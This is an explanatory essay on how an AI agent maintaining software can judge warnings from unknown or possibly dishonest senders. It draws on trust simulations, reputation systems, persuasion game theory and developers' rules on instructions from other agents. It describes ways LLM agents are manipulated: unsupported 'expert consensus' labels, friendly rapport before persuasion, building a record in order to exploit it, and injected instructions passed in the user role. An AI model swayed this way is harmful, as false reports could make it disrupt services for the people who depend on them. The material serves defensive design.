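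A receiver may know that a certain share of its sources are unreliable, but not which ones. Ball, Koliousis and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation and higher-order evidence*, simulated communities in this position. Each had 64 members, all in contact with one another, who had to find out whether a new option was better than an old one. The old option succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, but as far as the members knew, the new one might have been slightly worse. At each step, members who thought the new option was probably better tried it 64 times, and all members reported their results to the others.

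Some members were unreliable. In one version they reported random results, and in the other they lied, reporting every success as a failure and vice versa. The rest followed one of two strategies. Trusting members treated every report as accurate. The paper motivates this strategy with the view of Reid, Burge and Coady that hearers may believe speakers by default. Discounting members knew what share of the community was reliable and gave each report only that much confidence. The table shows how often the communities that reached agreement settled on the right answer, over 500 runs per combination.

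| Unreliable members | What they report | Right answer, trusting | Right answer, discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| 25% | Random results | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| 50% | Random results | 86.2% | 97.7% |
| 75% | Random results | 70.0% | 96.9% |
| 25% | Reversed results | 87.2% | 97.6% |
| 50% | Reversed results | 39.8% | 98.4% |
| 75% | Reversed results | 1.8% | 93.8% |

When a quarter of the members were incompetent, trusting everybody did almost no harm, because random mistakes don't favor any particular answer and the accurate reports outweigh them. The same number of liars did noticeable harm, and when half the community lied, the members who trusted everybody were wrong more often than right. The default level of trust therefore matters much more when strangers may be lying than when they may only be incompetent.

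Ball and colleagues conclude that discounting is more accurate but typically slower. The evidence that it is slower is mixed. Among communities that reached the right answer, those that discounted took fewer steps on average in four of the six settings with unreliable members, though their median time was shorter in only two. The comparison also leaves out the many trusting communities that never reached the right answer.

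The discounting members knew the exact share of unreliable members, which a real receiver would not. The liars also never changed their behaviour in response to the discount. And a single discount for the whole community doesn't account for liars in influential positions. In a second set of simulations, on a network of 1,005 people built from a research institution's emails, Ball and colleagues made only the ten best-connected members unreliable and had everyone else use the trusting strategy. When the ten lied, the median time for average confidence in the truth to reach 70% rose from 1,250 steps to 2,000. Because fewer than 1% of members were unreliable, discounting everyone by that rate would have changed almost nothing. These results come from only ten runs of each version.

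### Using a stranger's incentives

A receiver that knows nothing about a sender's past may still be able to infer what the sender stands to gain. Kerem Oktar, Theodore Sumers and Thomas Griffiths have built a Bayesian model of this kind of vigilance. In the model, the speaker chooses what to say based on how much each statement would benefit the listener and the speaker. The listener works backwards from the statement, using what it knows of the speaker's *incentives* (what the speaker gains from each choice the listener might make) and *intentions* (how much the speaker cares about the listener's interests). A recommendation is strong evidence if the person making it loses money by it, but it reveals little if that person earns a commission and does not care about the buyer, because they would have made it whether or not it was good for the buyer.

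The maintaining agent can do a simpler version of this calculation. It estimates the probability *s* that this sender would raise the alarm whether or not the package was malicious, and assumes that the sender otherwise behaves like the honest scanner. In the earlier formula for the likelihood ratio, *s* replaces the attackers' share. With a prior of 10%, an alarm from a sender with little to gain (*s* = 5%) raises the probability of tampering to 51%. If the sender sells a competing package and *s* is 50%, the probability rises to only 17%. If wrongly dismissing an alarm is four times as bad as wrongly acting on one, the agent's break-even probability is 20%, so it should act only on the first alarm.

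By the same reasoning, a maintainer who reports tampering in their own package deserves more belief than a competitor, since a false report would hurt the maintainer's reputation. This only holds if the maintainer is really the one writing, because an attacker who has taken over the account doesn't care about that reputation. A stranger with no visible motive may also be hiding one. It can help to ask who would benefit from the action the report calls for, since that doesn't require knowing who sent it. For example, many people might want a particular website offline, but few would gain from having its owner run an extra scan.

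*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu et al., 2025) tested whether language models reason this way. In controlled experiments adapted from research on people, the models discounted advice from biased sources much as people do and as the Bayesian model predicts. With real sponsored adverts, where the speaker's motive is mixed in with a lot of other text, the models' judgements followed the Bayesian predictions much less closely, partly because the additional information distracted them. Prompting the models to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives brought their judgements substantially closer to the predictions.

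The models could evidently use information about motives but did not reliably do so when nothing drew attention to it. Messages between agents are likely to resemble the adverts more than the controlled experiments, since a sender that wants to mislead will not disclose what it stands to gain. A developer could have the receiving agent write down what the sender would gain before it judges the report. Wu and colleagues' result makes this worth trying, though they tested product advice rather than software warnings.

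### What currently sways language models

Some features of a message, such as a claim to expertise, influence language models even though a liar can produce them effortlessly. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models 900 yes-or-no questions, 300 each on reading comprehension, general reasoning and ethics. They added a line to the prompt saying that some number of friends, experts or other LLMs had all given a particular answer. They chose that answer at random, so it was right half the time and contained no information about the truth.

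When nine "experts" gave the wrong answer, the models agreed with them on 37% of the reading questions, compared with 16% when the same answer came from nine other LLMs. The figures were 39% and 16% on the reasoning questions, and 64% and 39% on the ethics questions. The models got about 11% of the reading questions wrong with no advice, so wrong answers from other LLMs did fairly little damage there. Friends had about as much influence as LLMs.

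Bajaj and Tiganj also had one human and one LLM give opposite answers. The models seldom changed their answer, but when they did, they moved towards a human expert 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of question. If the human was only a friend, they moved towards the other LLM more often than the human.

Giving experts more weight than friends is generally reasonable, and the models could not have known that these experts' answers were random. But they gave that weight to an unsupported label, and anyone who can message an agent can claim that nine domain experts agree. Unless the receiver can confirm who the experts are, it should treat the label as no better supported than the rest of the stranger's message. The four models were fairly small or date from 2024 and 2025, and they had to answer yes or no without explanation, so newer agents with time to reason may do better.

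Friendliness has a similar effect. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could persuade another copy of itself to change its answer. They used 434 contested questions, such as whether the Moon has an atmosphere, and 1,225 comparisons between politicians. In some conditions, the two copies first exchanged a few friendly messages unrelated to the question. In others, a system prompt told the receiving copy that the two had a trusting relationship, such as a long collaboration. The persuasive argument was the same in every condition.

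Without any friendly introduction, the argument changed 36% to 78% of answers to the contested questions, depending on the model, and 23% to 61% of the political comparisons. Buyl and colleagues found that each way of building trust, averaged across its variants, increased these rates significantly. The most effective approach generally combined friendly conversation with the system prompt. Telling a model only that it was talking to another AI had less effect than describing a specific relationship of trust.

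Many of the questions in this experiment have sensible arguments on both sides, so a changed answer was not necessarily a false acceptance. But the models changed their answers more often when the sender was friendly, even though the evidence was the same. An attacker can be as friendly as an honest sender, so friendliness should not change the likelihood ratio. Asking a model how much it trusts its partner would not have revealed the problem, because the models' answers to a standard psychological questionnaire about trust had either little correlation or a strong negative correlation with how easily they were persuaded.

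### Developers' rules on messages from other agents

Companies that build language models publish documents describing how they want the models to behave, and these documents could set a default level of trust for unfamiliar sources. Anthropic and OpenAI both have clear rules about instructions from other agents, but their rules give little guidance on how far to believe those agents' reports.

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, divides the parties to a conversation by role. Claude acts on behalf of its *principals* and should give weight to their instructions. These principals are Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users of those products. Another AI agent can be a principal if it has one of these roles. For example, when one copy of Claude directs several others, it is their operator or user. It should treat what they send back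 as information, not as instructions, even though they are also copies of Claude.

Claude may take into account that a document, search result or tool output contains instructions, but it does not have to follow them, or those of an agent that is not a principal. Anthropic asks Claude to use good judgement about the content of such messages. For example, Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, and should be sceptical of unreliable websites. It should be courteous to agents that are courteous in return, and can treat them with suspicion if it becomes clear that they are adversarial or mean harm. It should also doubt unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.

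The constitution's guidance is close to Reid's default for established tools but less definite for unknown agents. It allows Claude to be suspicious once an agent's bad intentions are clear, which suggests some initial trust, but its general demand for judgement would also allow Fricker's approach of looking for grounds first. It does not say how much support an unknown agent's factual claim needs before Claude acts on it.

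OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions in a *chain of command*. The October 2025 version puts the document's own fundamental rules at the top, followed by instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and then guidelines that context can override. Tool messages, quoted text and images have no authority of their own, so a model should ignore instructions in them unless somebody higher in the chain has delegated authority to them. OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* describe changes including clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises, but none about messages from other agents.

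The default is therefore to disregard a stranger's instructions. The protection this gives depends on how the developer has connected the agents, because the application, not the model, labels each message with a role. OpenAI describes the user role as covering input from end users and as a catch-all for data a developer wants to provide. An outside agent's instructions carry a user's authority if the developer passes them to the model as ordinary text in the user role, but no authority if the developer passes them as a tool's output or quoted text.

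Under either company's rules, the maintaining agent should not take its service offline merely because an outside scanner told it to. It can still decide that the scanner's claim about the package justifies an outage, but the chain of command does not determine how strong that claim has to be. Whoever deploys the agent has to give it that standard, along with an estimate of who is likely to write to it and how much harm would come from acting on a false claim or ignoring a true one.

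## Using a source's track record and limiting its influence

If the maintaining agent later learns which of the scanner's warnings were true, it can count them and use the counts to judge the next warning. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) uses Paul Resnick and colleagues' definition of a *reputation system* as one that collects, distributes and aggregates this kind of feedback about participants' past behaviour. A developer can keep the counts in ordinary code outside the language model, even if they also train the model to use its peers' histories.

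### Counting true and false reports

The simplest estimate is the *Beta reputation score*. For a source that has sent *r* true reports and *s* false ones:

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

If 18 of the scanner's warnings were true and 2 were false, its score is 19/22, or 0.86. The formula effectively adds one imaginary true report and one imaginary false report to every source's record, so a source with no record scores 0.5, and a first true report raises its score to 0.67 instead of 1. *Decentralized reputation-based trust for assessing agent reliability under aggregate feedback* (Klos and La Poutré, 2004) derives the formula from the beta distribution, which shows how plausible each possible level of reliability is, given the record so far. The score is the average of that distribution.

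A source with 1 true and 1 false report has the same score as one with 9 of each, although the second record is much better evidence. With 18 true and 2 false, there is a 95% chance that the scanner's real reliability is between about 70% and 97%. For a single decision, only the average matters, because the expected loss depends on the probability that this report is true. The width of the range matters more when the agent is deciding whether to look for more evidence.

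The score estimates what share of the source's warnings are true, so the receiver can compare it with the break-even probability, p*. If p* is 80%, a score of 0.86 is enough to act on. The receiver should not also multiply the score's odds by its prior odds, because the score already reflects how common tampering was among the packages in the record. If the next package has a different prior probability of tampering, the receiver can first convert the score into a likelihood ratio. Suppose the packages in the record had a prior of 10%. Dividing the score's odds of 19 to 3 by the prior odds of 1 to 9 gives a likelihood ratio of 57. For an ordinary package with a prior of 1%, a warning from the same scanner raises the probability of tampering to only 37%.

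A starting score of 0.5 is too high for a channel open to anybody. With a p* of 20%, the agent would take the service offline on the first warning from any new sender. It can instead split the two imaginary reports according to the channel's record. If 15% of warnings from unknown senders have been true, each source starts with 0.3 imaginary true reports and 1.7 false ones. A newcomer then scores 0.15, while the scanner with 18 true reports and 2 false ones still scores 0.83. A low starting score also gives a source less reason to abandon a bad record and return under a new name, which computer scientists call *whitewashing*.

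All of this requires the receiver to eventually learn whether each report was true, but sometimes it learns only how a group of reports turned out. Klos and La Poutré designed a version for that case. Suppose the receiver relied on ten reports from ten sources and finds out only that eight were right. It then credits each source with 0.8 of a true report and 0.2 of a false one. In their simulations, the scores still followed the sources' real abilities, but those sources made only honest mistakes. A source that deliberately lied in one of the ten reports would still be credited with 0.8 of a true report.

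Sources also change. Somebody may take over the scanner's account, or its developer may release a worse version. Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail, who introduced the Beta reputation system in 2002, handle this by multiplying the old counts by a *forgetting factor*, a number below 1, each time a new report comes in. With a factor of 0.9, the counts can never add up to more than 10.

Suppose a source has sent 100 true reports and then starts lying. It takes 100 lies to bring its score down to 0.5 without forgetting, but only seven with a forgetting factor of 0.9. Forgetting also helps liars, since a lie counts for only a tenth of a report after 22 true ones. No source can score above 0.92 with this factor, so an agent with a p* of 95% could never act on a source's record alone.

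### A separate score for each subject

A scanner that has been right about 500 outdated packages might now report tampering for the first time. Its overall score would be nearly 1, but that score would be based almost entirely on a different kind of claim. Klos and La Poutré keep a separate reputation for each ability, and they count reliability in describing other agents as one of those abilities. A source that is good at spotting malware is therefore not automatically trusted to judge who else is trustworthy.

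In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang (2026) measured how much it helps to score LLM agents separately for each type of task. In the published results of 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, the best agent for phone tasks was not the best for payments or music. Giving every task to the best agent overall would have completed 48.8% of them, while giving each task to the best agent for its main app would have completed 54.2%. Both figures depend on choosing the best agents in hindsight from the same results, which probably inflates the second figure. On a harder set of tasks, using separate scores gained almost nothing.

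The drawback of separate scores is that each one rests on less evidence. A natural remedy is to borrow from related subjects, giving their results a reduced weight *w*:

estimate = (successes on this subject + w × successes on related subjects) / (attempts on this subject + w × attempts on related subjects)

In Xia and Wang's simulations, borrowing helped most when agents differed greatly, evidence was scarce, and agents that were good at one subject tended to be good at related ones. With one result per agent and subject, the average loss from choosing the wrong agent was 0.107 with borrowing and 0.176 without it, on a scale where 1 is the gap between a perfect agent and a useless one.

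Borrowing also lets an attacker transfer a reputation from an easy subject to a valuable one. Xia and Wang simulated an agent with a perfect record in a note-taking app and no record on phone tasks. Its estimated success rate on phone tasks is then (w × successes on notes) / (w × attempts on notes). The weight w cancels out, so the agent gets a perfect score for phone tasks after a single success with notes. The loss from choosing the wrong agent rose from 0 to 0.94. Neither a smaller weight nor a cap on the number of note-taking tasks would have helped.

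The defence that worked was to allow no borrowing until an agent has at least one result of its own on the subject. Xia and Wang warn that an attacker can get past this rule with extra effort, and their formula shows roughly how much. With *w* at 0.1, an agent with one failed phone task and 24 perfect note-taking tasks gets an estimate of 0.71 for phone tasks. With 240 note-taking tasks, all perfect, it gets 0.96. A cap on borrowed evidence is therefore useful again once the rule is in place.

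Part of the problem is that the formula has no starting counts. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, as the Beta score does, would slow the attack but not stop it. A single success with notes would then give an estimate of 0.52 for phone tasks, and 24 successes would give 0.77.

A program checked every outcome in these experiments, so nobody could lie about the record. The experiments also measured sources' ability rather than their honesty. To allow for dishonesty, the agent can keep a separate record for each action a source's reports would lead to, as it would when estimating how often strangers send false reports.

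### Judging a source by whether it agrees

Receivers often never learn whether a report was true, so they may count it as true if it fits what they already believe. This is partly sound, because under Bayes' rule a stranger who says something almost certainly false is probably unreliable.

Suppose the maintaining agent thinks a source is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, where a reliable source always tells the truth and an unreliable one says "tampered" or "clean" at random. The source reports tampering in a package that the agent had given a 10% chance of having been tampered with. The agent raises its probability that the package was tampered with to 25%, but lowers its probability that the source is reliable from 50% to 17%. The source then reports tampering in a second package and a third, each also with a prior of 10%. The third report raises the probability of tampering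 in that package only from 10% to 10.7%, and afterwards the agent gives the source less than a 1% chance of being reliable.

If the priors of 10% are right, so is this conclusion. But suppose an attack is under way and all three packages are malicious. The source has been right three times out of three, and a receiver that had checked would give it a Beta score of 0.8. The receiver that judged it by agreement has learned to ignore it, and believes it less with each warning. That receiver's trust in a source that calls three such packages clean rises from 50% to 85%, although nobody has checked anything. Because the receiver was wrong about the packages, it now trusts the wrong source and ignores the warnings that could correct its mistake.

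In *How Good Is Your Evidence and How Would You Know?* (2018), Ulrike Hahn, Christoph Merdes and Momme von Sydow distinguish *outcome-based* updating, where the receiver judges a source by what turned out to be true, from *expectation-based* updating, where the receiver judges it by what they already expected. They compared such strategies in simulations of agents that otherwise reasoned optimally. Misjudging the quality of evidence did real harm, though in some conditions the agents still reached accurate beliefs, and in others no strategy helped. In later work on formal models of source reliability, the same three researchers concluded that the leading Bayesian models leave open important questions about how a receiver should revise its trust.

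A liar can exploit a receiver that trusts reports for agreeing with what it already believes. *A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022) simulates agents that talk only about one another's honesty and try to be thought honest themselves. An agent decides whether a statement is a lie largely from the speaker's reputation and from how close the statement is to its own beliefs. Most agents also give themselves away in 10% of their lies, by a sort of blush. To be believed, the liars keep track of what each victim thinks and send back a slightly altered version of it, which is close enough to be accepted but still shifts the victim's beliefs a little.

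These simulations produced echo chambers and groups whose opinions froze. Enßlin and colleagues call their model's behaviour exaggerated and say that some of its effects may be artefacts of their modelling choices, so it is better evidence that lock-in can happen than of how often it does. Their agents also have almost nothing to go on except one another's statements, whereas the maintaining agent can compare a package with the published original.

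Agreement is still useful if the agent has good evidence that did not come from the source. If the agent has compared the files and found them identical, a report that they were tampered with should count against the source. But the agent should not count a report as false merely because it seemed improbable when it arrived. It is safer to leave unchecked reports out of the record and check a random sample of them, including some that the agent rejected. Otherwise a source that the agent has stopped believing cannot regain its trust.

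### Building a record in order to exploit it

Counting outcomes works well for a source whose reliability is a fixed trait, such as a scanner with a certain error rate. But a source that wants to mislead can choose when to be reliable. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) presents models in which a receiver has to decide whether to trust somebody whose motives are uncertain. In these models, a person becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, so even somebody with bad motives has a reason to be truthful for a while. At some point, that person may benefit from misleading the receiver to "cash in" on this credibility. Morris (1997) describes the bad adviser in Sobel's work, and in a later paper by Roland Benabou and Guy Laroque, as investing in a reputation by telling the truth and exploiting it by lying.

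Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, explain the timing with a small example adapted from David Kreps and Robert Wilson. Their example is about a board filling a post, but it also applies to reports. A receiver decides five times whether to rely on a source. The source has a one-third chance of being a good type, which is always honest, and a two-thirds chance of being a bad type, which prefers lying but also wants the receiver to keep relying on it. Relying on the source is worth 1 if it is honest and 0 if it lies, and doing without it is worth 0.5, so the receiver breaks even when the chance of an honest report is 50%.

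If there were only one round, the receiver would not use the source. With five rounds, there is an equilibrium (neither side gains by changing only its own strategy) in which the bad type is honest for three rounds, lies with probability one half in the fourth, and always lies in the fifth. The table tracks a source that has not yet lied.

| Round | Probability that the source is honest this time | Beta score before the round |
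|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 67% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.83 |

The Beta score rises as the source becomes more dangerous. Both types of source send the first three honest reports, so those reports don't change the probability that the source is a good type. The fourth raises that probability from one third to one half.

The receiver still benefits, because in the first three rounds it gets honest reports from a source that is probably bad, which it could not have got in a single encounter. A source with something to lose is useful even if its motives are poor. Salonen and Wiberg point out that this equilibrium is not the only one. The example also depends on both sides knowing when the relationship ends, but an attacker usually has a better idea than the receiver of when it plans to stop.

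When the stakes vary, the attacker can lie before the last round, as soon as one lie is worth more than all future use of its credibility. Suppose a source sends the maintaining agent 50 true reports about trivial faults, each saving 10 in costs, and then one false report of tampering that causes an outage costing 10,000. The source's score was 0.98 before the lie and is 0.96 after it. The agent has lost 20 times what it gained from the source, but the score is still high enough for the source to do the same thing again.

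One option is to begin with small decisions and let the stakes grow. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) found that rising stakes can sustain honest communication when the receiver of the reports may have a hidden bias, because a biased receiver behaves well in order to be trusted with larger decisions later. The greater the possible conflict of interest, the smaller the stakes should be at first and the faster they should grow. The method is less reliable when the source is the one with hidden motives. Starting small then gets rid of impatient attackers, but patient ones can stay honest until the largest decision, which comes at the end, when they have no further reason to behave.

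Concern for reputation can also keep honest sources from reporting what they know. *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) models an adviser who wants the same thing as the decision maker, but whom the decision maker suspects of a bias towards one option. Biased advisers recommend that option more often, so recommending it damages an adviser's reputation. In Morris's earlier working paper, the damage occurs even if the advice turns out to be correct. An adviser who cares enough about future influence may then withhold a true recommendation, and in the extreme case the advice conveys no information.

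A scanner whose maker sells a rival package is in this position. Each warning about the competing product looks self-serving, so the scanner may not report a fault that is real but minor. In the working paper, an honest adviser can be truthful when the decision is important enough, but no information gets through when it is too unimportant. This suggests that warnings of tampering may still get through, but a receiver that punishes unwelcome reports may never see some true ones.

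### Letting a source do only as much harm as it has done good

The false outage in the example was possible because the score depended on the number of reports, regardless of how much each one mattered. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) proposes limiting how much harm a source can do instead of estimating how honest it is. The method, called the *Influence Limiter*, was designed for recommender systems, which use some people's ratings to predict what another person will like. It borrows from prediction markets, where traders gain or lose according to whether they moved the market's forecast towards the truth.

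Applied to the maintaining agent, it works as follows:

1. Every source starts with a small allowance of c/n. Here *n* is the number of fake identities the agent wants to withstand, and *c* is the total damage it is willing to accept from all of them.
2. When a source sends a report, the agent notes its own probability before and after taking the report into account.
3. When the truth comes out, the agent works out whether that change made its prediction better or worse, and by how much. It adds any improvement to the source's balance and subtracts any harm.
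4. The agent limits how far the source's next report can move the probability, so that the worst possible harm is no more than the source's balance.

A source can do at most c/n more harm than the good it has already done. An attacker who controls *n* identities can therefore do at most n × c/n, or *c*, in net damage. This holds whatever order the reports come in and however few honest sources there are, under what Resnick and Sami call mild technical assumptions about the attacks. A source maximizes its influence by being accurate. It gains no influence by repeating what another source has just said, because the repeated report changes nothing.

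In a numerical version of this mechanism, the agent measures error as the squared difference between its probability and the truth, counting tampering as 1 and no tampering as 0. The largest possible error is 1, when the agent is certain and wrong. A source moves the probability by a fraction of the distance it recommends. That fraction equals the source's balance, capped at 1. The agent then credits or charges the source with the same fraction of the change in error that its full recommendation would have caused. Because that change is at most 1, the charge can never exceed the balance.

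If *c* is 1 and *n* is 1,000, each source starts with a balance of 0.001. Suppose the agent's prior is 10% and an alarm would raise the probability to 67% if the agent believed it fully. A new source's alarm raises it only to 10.06%. The source's balance then grows by 70% if the alarm proves true and shrinks by 43% if it proves false. After 13 true alarms in a row, the balance is 0.98 and the source has almost full influence. An honest scanner whose alarms are true two times in three needs about 42 alarms to reach that balance. A thousand fake identities that lie from the start together do no more damage than one confident mistake.

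### What the limit costs honest sources

A receiver could achieve perfect security by ignoring everybody, so Resnick and Sami also calculated how much useful information the Influence Limiter discards. Their first theorem shows that the extra error caused by holding back each honest source, added up over everything it ever reports on, is at most a constant times log(n/c).

The loss grows slowly because a source's balance grows by multiplication. With *c* at 1, raising *n* from a thousand to a million makes the starting allowance a thousand times smaller but only doubles the logarithm, from 6.9 to 13.8. In the numerical version, the honest scanner needs about 85 alarms to gain full influence instead of 42. Protecting against a thousand times as many fake identities therefore about doubles the information lost from each honest source. This loss is modest for a scanner that reports every day,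 but a stranger's single urgent, true warning has little influence because the stranger never gets beyond the starting allowance.

The second theorem is that any method that keeps the damage from *n* fake identities below *c* must, in the worst case, discard information of order log(n/c) from every honest source. The proof uses attackers that guess at random. By luck, some will look well informed, and the receiver can't tell them from real experts until it has seen many reports.

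If 1,000 identities answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about one of them will get the first ten right. If a million do, about one will get the first 20 right. A logarithm appears because multiplying the number of identities by 1,000 adds only ten answers to the luckiest one's perfect record. A perfect record of ten reports is therefore good evidence when there are only a few possible sources, but not when somebody could have created a thousand identities and kept the luckiest.

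Unlimited fake identities therefore make every report worthless. No matter how long a perfect record the receiver requires, an attacker with enough identities will have one that meets the requirement by chance. In the Influence Limiter, the allowance c/n approaches zero as *n* grows, and a source that starts with no influence can never earn any. Resnick and Sami conclude that a recommender that could withstand unlimited fake identities would have to discard all information from honest sources.

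Two other results fit this picture. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009) covers a class of recommenders and gives a limit on how far manipulators can distort predictions for a user who has already rated *m* products, when a share *q* of all the data comes from manipulators:

distortion ≤ (1/m) × ln(1 / (1 − q))

With half the data manipulated, the limit is 0.07 after 10 of the user's own ratings and 0.007 after 100. A receiver's own experience is a strong defence, even against manipulators who coordinate. But as the share of fake data approaches 100%, the limit grows without bound. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a protocol that limits the damage each malicious or incompetent user can do. This guarantee applies to each malicious user separately, so a receiver still needs some reason to think there are not too many of them.

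In practice, the protection has to come from making identities scarce. The agent might accept reports only from sources that pay a deposit or that a known organisation vouches for. It can then choose *n* based on what an attacker could afford. An attacker can also use fake identities together to fabricate a majority, which is a separate danger from each identity's track record.

### What the measure of damage leaves out

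The limit applies to net damage, so a source that has been very useful can later do as much harm as it did good, plus its allowance. The exploitation that Sobel described is still possible, but it can no longer leave the receiver much worse off than if the receiver had ignored the source from the beginning. This may not reassure a receiver that has come to depend on what the source provides.

The measure also counts only the immediate effect of each report. If a false report makes the agent misread the next three sources, the Influence Limiter penalizes the liar only for the first error. Resnick and Sami point out that traders in a prediction market can mislead later traders in the same way, though with difficulty. They consider the danger greater in recommender systems, because an attacker who knows the formula can work out how one rating will affect later predictions. They leave a measure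 that includes these indirect effects to future work.

For an agent that takes actions, the most serious omission is the harm from a wrong decision, which prediction error doesn't measure. If the threshold p* is 12% and the agent's probability is 11.9%, a source with a tiny balance can push the probability over the threshold and cause a full outage, although the prediction has hardly changed. Every prediction also carries equal weight, so a source can build up its balance on trivial faults and then use it on one important report.

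The maintaining agent could deal with both problems by keeping each source's balance in money. It would credit the source with what its reports had saved, and let a report change the decision only if the balance covered the cost of a false acceptance. The source with 50 true reports worth 10 each would have a balance of about 500, far too little to cause an outage costing 10,000 on its word alone. Net losses would still stay within the allowance. But an honest scanner with the same record would be equally unable to change such a decision when it found real tampering, and the theorem guaranteeing a small loss of information does not cover this version. When a source's balance is too low, the agent needs evidence that does not depend on that source.

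## When the sender knows the threshold

Most of the calculations so far have taken the senders' behaviour as given. But a sender that knows what evidence the maintaining agent requires before taking the service offline can supply exactly that evidence. Game theory suggests that the agent may then learn nothing from the sender or nearly everything, depending on what the sender can prove and which side can commit in advance.

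### When lying is free

Suppose an attacker wants the outage whether or not the package is malicious, and can write anything without effort or penalty. The attacker will always send whichever message makes an outage most likely. An agent that understands this learns nothing from the message and stays at its prior of 10%. Economists call such unverifiable messages *cheap talk*.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies senders whose interests differ only partly from the receiver's. The sender knows a number, and in equilibrium it reveals only which of several ranges the number falls into. Suppose a scanner reports the severity of a fault to an agent, and severity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent wants its response to match the severity, and the scanner always wants a response 0.1 stronger. If the agent believed exact figures, the scanner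 would inflate them. But the scanner can credibly say whether the severity is above or below 0.3, and the agent then responds with the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. At a severity of exactly 0.3, the scanner wants a response of 0.4, which is halfway between the two. It therefore prefers the weaker response below 0.3 and the stronger one above it, so it has no reason to lie. If the scanner wanted a response stronger by 0.25 or more, its messages would carry no information.

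A sender whose wishes do not depend on the truth can still be informative if the receiver has more than two options. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, 2023) describes an expert who gets a payoff of 4 if a policymaker adopts one policy, 3 for another policy and 1 for neither. The policymaker starts at 50–50 on which policy is right and will adopt one only if at least 60% sure. Because the expert prefers either policy to none, it can credibly reveal something about which is better, and this raises its payoff from 1 to 3. An attacker shares no such interest with an agent that can only leave the service on or turn it off.

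### A sender that commits to a reporting policy

A sender can do much better if it commits in advance to a policy for what it will report. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction regardless of guilt and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both put the probability of guilt at 30%, and the judge convicts if it reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, and must by law report the result in full.

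With no investigation, the judge always acquits. An investigation that always found the truth would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three in seven innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones then look guilty. The judge convicts all 60, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions. She is right 70% of the time, no more often than if she had acquitted everybody.

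A vendor that profits from outages, perhaps because it sells repairs, could do the same to the maintaining agent. Suppose the prior probability that a package is malicious is 10% and both errors are equally bad, so the agent acts when that probability reaches 50%. The vendor publishes a scanner that flags every malicious package and one in nine clean ones. Of 1,000 packages, it flags 100 malicious and 100 clean ones, so a flagged package is 50% likely to be malicious and the agent acts. The vendor gets its outage 20% of the time, and the agent is right 90% of the time, the same as if it had ignored the scanner.

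This works only if the policy binds the vendor. The vendor would still like to raise the alarm after finding a package clean, and if the agent thinks the vendor can do so, the alarm is cheap talk again. A published program can provide the commitment, since users can read what triggers the alarm. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) mentions institutional rules and reputation as other ways to commit, though a source with a good record can still lie. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) shows how enforceable payment contracts can replace a commitment to a reporting policy.

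Commitment may also hold only some of the time. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* gives the example of a central bank that normally issues an honest official report but sometimes releases whatever the country's leader wants. For the maintaining agent, the equivalent risk is that an attacker has taken over the scanner's account and raises the alarm every time. For an alarm to reach the 50% threshold, the scanner can falsely flag at most 11.1% of clean packages, including any flagged because of a takeover. If the chance of a takeover is 5%, the vendor's own policy can falsely flag only about 6.4% of clean packages. If the chance of a takeover is above 11.1%, no alarm reaches the threshold, however honest the vendor is.

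Hidden tests weaken the evidence too. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) considers a sender that may run several experiments and choose which results to disclose. A favourable result then has to be stronger evidence than it would be under full commitment, to offset the results the receiver never saw. A single alarm from the honest scanner, which flags 5% of clean packages, raises the probability of tampering from 10% to 67%. If the vendor secretly runs five independent scans and shows only one that raised the alarm, about 23% of clean packages will produce an alarm to show, and the probability rises to only 33%. Hidden testing may also hurt the vendor. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), senders can fall short of their full persuasion payoff when receivers are unsure whether the sender can run extra experiments, so an honest vendor has a reason to publish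 every scan.

### Committing to a stricter threshold

The agent can also commit first. Suppose it announces that it will act on the vendor's alarms only if they raise the probability of tampering to 80%. Its break-even probability is still 50%, and it should keep using that for its own logs, which do not adapt to its threshold. The vendor now does best with a scanner that gives false alarms for one clean package in 36. The outage occurs 12.5% of the time, and the agent is right 97.5% of the time. If the vendor can make its scanner as accurate as it likes, the general formula is:

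outage rate = prior probability / threshold

The table applies this to a prior of 10%.

| Announced threshold | False alarms per 100 clean packages | Outage rate | How often the agent is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.1 | 20% | 90% |
| 67% | 5.6 | 15% | 95% |
| 80% | 2.8 | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| 95% | 0.6 | 10.5% | 99.5% |

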